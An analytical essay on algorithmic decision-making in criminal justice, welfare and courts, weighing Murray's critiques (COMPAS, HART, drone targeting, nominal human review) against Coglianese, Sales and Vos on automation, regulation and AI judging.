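COMPAS scores defendants and offenders on how likely they are to reoffend. According to Probation Quarterly, prison and probation services in some parts of the US use it. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by ProPublica journalists, followed more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

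A risk tool can treat two groups equally by some measures and unequally by another. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 50 reoffend in the first and 20 in the second. In each group, the tool labels 60% of the reoffenders high risk, and 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend. In the first group, it gives the high-risk label to 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, so 40% of the 50 people who do not reoffend are labelled high risk. In the second, it gives the label to 12 people correctly and 8 wrongly, so 10% of the 80 who do not reoffend are labelled high risk. As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all three percentages.

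Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Harkens, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argues that such trade-offs are inherent in these tools, and that public authorities' policy choices make them worse without adequate legal oversight. Leaving the decision to a supplier is harder to defend than having a legislature make it openly.

COMPAS also shows how courts can tolerate secrecy. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with a COMPAS score in the file, and Loomis complained that he could not examine the method because it was a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using the scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. A warning seems a weak remedy for automation bias, since a judge who has read it still doesn't know whether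 a particular score is wrong.

Babuta explains in *Innocent Until Predicted Guilty?* that Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) used 34 variables to put people into high, moderate or low risk groups. It was a random forest, in which hundreds of decision trees each make a forecast and the most common one becomes the result. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* describes it as one of the first algorithmic models that a UK police force used in operations. Custody officers consulted it when deciding who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution, so someone could lose that chance because of a wrong forecast. The variables included two kinds of postcode, according to Computer Weekly, which by February 2025 called the tool defunct. Postcodes raise the same problem as in Oakland, because they can stand in for how poor people are or how often the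 police visit.

### How much of this is machine learning?

Of these four systems, only HART clearly illustrates the opacity that Murray associates with machine learning. SyRI may have been a simple decision tree, and its main faults were secrecy and a badly drafted law. The obstacle to Loomis's challenge to COMPAS was a trade secret. PredPol's method was public, so Lum and Isaac could test it, and the bias they found came from police records. An officer mapping the same records by hand would have made much the same mistake.

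This helps Murray in one way, because secrecy and bad data are easier to fix than mathematics that nobody can follow, and a legislature can order disclosure. But the cases give less support to the idea that AI itself threatens the rule of law, and a law aimed only at machine learning might not have covered some of them.

### The case for automated government

Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, draws a different lesson from HART, citing research that found it better than experienced police officers at predicting who would reoffend. The four benefits of automation he lists include this accuracy, speed and lower cost, and an audit trail that lets others review a decision. Software also gives the same answer to the same facts on a Friday afternoon as on a Monday morning, whereas officials may decide differently.

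People wait months for some public decisions, and a faster system that makes fewer mistakes would help many of them more than a better right of appeal. But a tool can outperform officials and still be no better than a much simpler one. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Anyone can check such a formula by hand, so a public body that prefers an opaque tool should have to show what it gains from the opacity. Even a perfect audit trail does not help a claimant who is not allowed to see it.

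Cary Coglianese, a professor of administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can fit within existing American law. On due process, US courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interests, including cost. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes and costs less may do well on that test. On delegation, a human must state precisely what an algorithm should optimise, so it may have less freedom than an official with a vague mandate. On transparency, an agency can give adequate reasons by explaining the tool's purpose, data and testing, without publishing every line of code. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese adds that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than today's bureaucracy, though it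 may lack empathy.

A British case supports part of this. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data confidential did not excuse this failure. The court applied the ordinary equality duty on public bodies and did not need a new law on AI.

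Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, raises a more basic doubt about whether decisions made with machine learning can be truly public. On this view, administrative law has to rethink what counts as harm, and a low error rate would not resolve the doubt. Sales (2025) takes a position between the two. He welcomes automation but thinks judicial review is only partly ready for it.

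Murray's cases are good evidence against the view that public bodies can be trusted to automate without supervision. They are weaker evidence against Coglianese, who defends responsible use and could condemn SyRI as readily as Murray does. They also leave mostly open whether automated systems do worse than human officials. Oakland's records were skewed by where officers had chosen to look, and going back to those officers' judgement would not remove the skew.

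Murray's best reply is about who can use the existing law. The Hague judgment and the facial recognition case both depended on claimants backed by organisations and on systems that were already public knowledge. Someone who loses £60 a week because of a score they have never heard of has neither advantage, and they can't use even a favourable legal test until someone tells them the score existed.

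## Human review, binding law and limits on machine judging

A lot therefore depends on what the state must do before anyone complains. In the 2024 article, Murray calls for a policy on automated decisions in public services. The proposal has three layers:

- *A policy.* Public bodies would have to use tools that meet standards of fairness, justice and transparency. A claimant would gain a standard to hold the department to.
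- *Regulatory oversight.* A regulator would check that public bodies keep to the policy. This could help even people who never learn that a tool scored them, because the regulator need not wait for a complaint.
- *Safeguards.* The body that uses the tool would have to adopt enough protections to ensure that it respects the individuals it deals with.

Timing matters most for the second layer. A regulator that examined a fraud tool before the department switched it on could catch a badly chosen threshold before it affected thousands of honest claimants, while a tribunal would hear from them one at a time. But the regulator would need access to the tool and would need staff who understand it. Black and Murray point out that checking compliance takes different capacities from writing rules or punishing breaches, so giving an existing regulator a new duty without more money may not change much.

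UK data protection law already relies heavily on human review, the obvious candidate for a safeguard. But four years before the article, Murray gave good reasons to doubt that adding a person makes an automated decision safe.

### The operator and the SIM card

In 2020 Murray told van den Meerssche that diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons were focusing on the wrong problem. They were discussing a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Murray supports a ban, but thinks weapons with a human in the loop are already a serious problem.

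The example in the interview and the Asser Lecture is the American use of drones in Afghanistan. It works roughly like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tracks mobile phones and identifies a SIM card linked to someone on a target list.
2. The card turns up near another card that the agency has been looking for, which makes it seem more likely that this is the right person.
3. An operator in the United States receives the match and has to decide whether to authorise the strike.

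Murray imagines the drone operator as a 23-year-old flight lieutenant. The NSA, the CIA and the drone's own systems all indicate that this is the target, and the chain of command has approved the release of weapons. Murray thinks very few people would refuse, and calls the operator "the biological switch that the machine is pressing".

Automation bias is only part of the problem. A SIM card identifies a phone, not the person carrying it, so even an operator who completely distrusts the match may have no way to find out whether the target lent the phone to someone else.

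Murray's counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The system reported five missiles, not the massive strike Murray remembers, and Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve far more. This detail helps Murray's argument, because Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the machine.

The interview gives no figures for how often operators refuse a strike, and a low refusal rate could mean either that the targeting is accurate or that nobody is checking it. A better test is to slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. A benefits department could do this fairly cheaply with old files.

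### What a reviewer needs

Murray wanted drone operators to know how the system gathered and processed its data as well as what it concluded. He also wanted a more robust process for authorising strikes, with politicians overseeing the technology more closely, and he wanted militaries to use fewer human-in-the-loop systems.

These doubts are compatible with a call for safeguards, provided that the human reviewer does more than formally approve the output. The drone operator approves an output within seconds, before it takes effect, using material that the machine selected. An official who reviews a benefit decision after a complaint may have days, and also hears from the claimant, who often knows the missing fact, such as that an employer reported the same wages twice. Murray's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to officials who approve a queue of flagged claims than to those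 who hear a complaint. But many people never complain, so a system that waits for complaints won't review their cases.

A useful reviewer of benefit claims would need at least the following:

- *Time.* Suppose a tool flags 6,500 claims. Reviewing each for 20 minutes takes about 2,170 hours, more than a year's work for one person. At two minutes each it takes about six weeks, but two minutes is barely enough to open the file.
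- *Evidence.* The reviewer needs the payslips and the reason for the flag. A score of 87 out of 100 gives them nothing to check.
- *Expertise.* Summers warns that reviewers may lack the know-how, as well as the time, to check a decision properly. They need to know the benefit rules and the mistakes that the tool tends to make.
- *Power to overturn, and a reason to use it.* Murray adds the second point in the 2026 lecture, where he fears "nominal human supervision" by people with no incentive to depart from the algorithm. A reviewer who must clear 40 files a day, and has to write a page of explanation only when disagreeing with the tool, will probably agree with it most of the time.

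Proper review reduces the savings that made automation attractive, and for some decisions it may cost nearly as much as having an official decide in the first place. In those cases, it would be better to leave the decision to a well-tested system with a real appeal or to give it back to an official. A quick glance by a tired reviewer still costs money, adds little accuracy and may take the decision outside the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions.

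### The case against relying on ethics codes

Companies and public bodies could adopt such standards voluntarily, and in 2019 many governments and firms were publishing ethical principles for AI. Black and Murray object to this voluntary approach on two grounds.

The first, normative objection is that lists of good behaviour push law to the edge of the debate. When a voluntary commitment conflicts with a commercial legal duty, a company will follow the legal duty. Codes work better in professions with long-standing norms, settled ways of turning principles into practice, and a licensing body. A doctor can lose the right to practise for ignoring medical ethics, but no body has that power over data scientists.

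The second objection is empirical. Computer ethics was widely debated in the 1980s and 1990s, but the debate had mostly ended by the early 2000s, when it was clear that ethics was too soft to control a large commercial internet. By around 2010, a few platforms were setting the rules through their contracts with users. This history is suggestive, but it is one case, and governments' reluctance to regulate may have contributed more to the outcome than the ethics codes did. Black and Murray partly accept this when they describe the codes as a crutch for governments that did not want to set hard standards.

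In the interview with van den Meerssche, Murray applies the argument to a more promising approach, associated with the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, which brings lawyers into software design. He admires it but thinks start-ups looking for an advantage will happily stay ignorant of the law. He gives the example of Uber, which in his view failed to comply with taxi regulations more than it disrupted the taxi business. He therefore wants a regulator and a legal code enforced by people outside the company.

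Van den Meerssche suggested to Murray that law is itself entangled with the power of technology companies. Murray agreed that commercial interests have captured much of it, and said that a law for AI made in these conditions would probably be no better than an ethical framework. After this large concession, the remaining argument for binding law is that a court can enforce a statute against a company that dislikes it. That is valuable only if the company's lobbyists did not write the statute.

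Murray also thinks the law can be too strict. If it made developers bear all the risk of harm, start-ups could not afford to compete, and AI might end up like the pharmaceutical industry, with five or six dominant firms. He thinks governments were probably right to leave the internet alone in the 1990s but should have revisited that decision around 2005.

### Risk-based regulation and the EU AI Act

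Under risk-based regulation, legal duties grow with the harm a use of AI is expected to cause. The Asser Lecture rejects this approach because everyday assistants also affect people's autonomy. Suggesting a restaurant does no measurable harm, but an assistant that also picks the news, route to work and next flat for each of its millions of users may shape their lives more than a high-risk system they encounter once. A regulator that assesses each use separately could miss this combined effect.

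A year earlier, in 2019, Black and Murray had argued that regulation should manage the risks of different uses of AI. The two positions are closer than they look, because Black and Murray also complained that people treat the risks of AI as separate harms to individuals and overlook risks to the whole system. A gradual loss of autonomy across a society is one such risk. On this reading, Murray's objection is to lists of risky uses that leave such effects out.

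The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, is binding and largely risk-based. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on listed high-risk uses, including systems that assess who is entitled to public benefits and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Most other uses face much lighter duties. For an ordinary assistant, the main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. But the Act also forbids manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, and makers of general-purpose models have duties of their own.

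The EU AI Act addresses part of Murray's worry about human review. Article 14, as quoted in Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and it mentions automation bias. The Act also requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it demands much more than a signature. However, it does not cover the flight lieutenant's case, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it does not bind the British benefits system.

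Murray identifies a real gap, since an assistant that narrows its user's options without deceiving anyone gets little attention under the Act. But his alternative is hard to apply. Almost all software affects choices, and a regulator with 200 staff cannot examine restaurant suggestions as carefully as benefit refusals. Murray himself made a judgement about risk when he told van den Meerssche that most of the harmful uses of AI would be by states, in areas such as immigration, social housing, sickness benefits and tax. A sensible version of his view would keep the ranking by risk and add a way to examine products that are harmless in each use but influential in total.

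### An International Office for AI

In the lecture, Murray also calls for an International Office for AI. In the interview, he describes a UN body that would set global standards, similar to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. He fears that otherwise the United States and China will each write rules that suit their own industries.

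Murray has doubts about leaving regulation to the EU. He said the GDPR was then the only truly effective legal limit on algorithmic decisions, and companies outside Europe often follow it to reach European customers. But it covers privacy but not autonomy more widely, and he finds it "quite colonial" for Europe to tell African countries, for instance, how to regulate. He would rather China and others helped write the standards, though he admits this may be impossible.

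The comparison with telecommunications is weaker than it sounds. Governments held an international conference on radio in 1906, only ten years after Marconi demonstrated the technology, because the airwaves were scarce and had to be shared. Black and Murray say that AI does not seem to raise the same scarcity problem, so countries have less immediate reason to cooperate. A better model in their paper is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the financial crisis. The board sets principles, countries put them into their own rules, and there is a system for monitoring whether they do.

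Taylor Woodcock, then a doctoral researcher, raised a more basic objection in a 2021 reply on the Asser Institute's blog. Woodcock agrees that algorithms threaten agency and that military decision aids deserve more attention. But Murray goes straight from the threat to the need for new law, and Woodcock thinks he should first show that existing law is inadequate. International law may already presume some level of human agency. The laws of war, for example, require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters. If an algorithm has eroded a commander's ability to make an informed decision, the attack might already be unlawful. Alternatively, the law may require only the right result, in which case a machine that distinguishes well enough would satisfy it.

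Woodcock is right about the order of the questions, and the answer probably differs by field. The laws of war are detailed and apply almost everywhere, but no comparable body of international law covers refusing a housing payment. Even where good rules exist, someone has to discover breaches, and secrecy about military software makes this difficult.

International bodies on AI now exist, but none is the office Murray described. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a regular dialogue between governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, but neither can impose standards. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is closer to Murray's concerns because it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it binds the countries that ratify it. However, it has no regulator that could inspect a tool, and it largely excludes defence.

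### Administering and adjudicating

By 2026 Murray had turned his attention to the courts. According to the City of London Solicitors' Company's *The Master's Lecture 2026* (2026), Sir Colin Birss invited him to address the conference of the Business and Property Courts judges. These judges hear large commercial disputes, which Murray expects human judges to continue deciding.

In the May lecture, Murray begins with people who can't get a lawyer. Between 60% and 70% of defendants in housing possession cases have no representation at the hearing, and 43.6% of the population have no local legal aid provider for housing. Many people already ask chatbots for help or use cheap services such as Garfield.AI, which drafts letters and claims. Murray accepts that these digital legal agents have a role, since many of their users previously had no legal help.

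Murray thinks AI should stop short of judging. He says in the lecture that it can summarise, predict, repeat and administer, but cannot weigh, decide, recognise or adjudicate. He fears that a £200 million contract dispute will get human lawyers, judges and discretion, while a tenant about to lose their home will get an algorithm's decision with only nominal human supervision.

Murray says the line is not always easy to draw, and the tenant's case shows why. In England, a landlord can seek possession on some grounds that oblige the court to grant it, such as rent arrears above a certain level. On other grounds, the court may grant it only if it thinks this reasonable, which calls for judgement. The first kind looks mechanical but can require judgement too. If the tenant claims compensation because the landlord left the roof leaking for a year, a successful claim may bring the arrears below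 the level. The court therefore has to decide whom to believe before it can work out the arrears.

Murray's own example of failure also fits the line badly. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that sent out more than 400,000 erroneous demands for welfare repayments between 2016 and 2020. Much of the error came from averaging annual income across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no job. Because this was highly mechanical administration, a rule that kept AI out of judging would not have stopped it, but a regulator who checked the method might have.

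"Cannot" could mean that AI lacks the ability to judge or that it should not be allowed to. If Murray means ability, a more capable model could disprove the claim. The lecture's conclusion suggests the second meaning, because Murray says there that the question is what justice requires, and that it requires someone capable of empathy, wisdom and moral judgement to make decisions that affect people's lives. This is a better argument, but it also makes demands on human courts, where a judge with 25 possession cases to hear in a morning may not have much time to exercise those qualities.

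Murray takes a firmer position in the lecture than in his earlier statements. In 2020 he did not oppose using AI to relieve the courts, and asked only for a debate about what people would lose. In 2026 he has an answer, at least for cases that call for judgement. He has also become more relaxed about AI in the rest of legal work. On one slide he says Richard Susskind, who has long predicted that technology would transform the legal profession, was right but about 20 years out on the timing.

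### Vos on routine decisions

Three weeks before Murray's lecture, Sir Geoffrey Vos gave a speech in Edinburgh that was much more favourable to machine decisions. As Master of the Rolls, Vos heads civil justice in England and Wales. He thinks machines will inevitably inform or direct routine judicial decisions for economic reasons, and that dedicated programs will decide many such cases as reliably as human judges. At first, courts would use them only when the parties agree. He expects agreement to become automatic quite soon, because a machine will be far quicker and cheaper.

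One of his examples is compensation for personal injury. Le Club des Juristes, a group of French lawyers, has recommended considering algorithms for it, and Vos describes the assessment as largely mechanical once a machine has every relevant recent judgment. This seems plausible for valuing a broken wrist, but less so when the insurer says the claimant is exaggerating.

Vos also thinks people should give up a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after careful debate and new legislation. He believes human judges should make the final appellate decisions about basic rights. The government might use AI to set someone's pension, he says, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the decision. He warns that pressure to clear backlogs could lead to machines being used in unsuitable cases, and he leaves open whether a machine could ever be the "independent and impartial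 tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

Murray and Vos agree on much, and differ mostly over cases that are routine for the court but not mechanical. Possession claims are a good example, because courts hear them constantly but a tenant may face only one in a lifetime. The first platform from the Online Procedure Rule Committee, which Vos chairs and which writes the rules for online justice, also deals with possession claims.

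Consent may protect tenants less than Vos hopes. A landlord with 200 properties will want the fast route. A tenant who understands the choice may prefer to wait for a judge, since every month of delay is another month at home, but a tenant without a lawyer may just click "agree". The value of the promised human appeal also depends on the appeal rules. In the English civil courts, an appeal usually needs permission, and the appeal court normally reviews the first decision instead of hearing the case again. Unless Parliament changed this for machine decisions, a tenant who lost because the program got the argument about the roof wrong might never get to explain it to a person.
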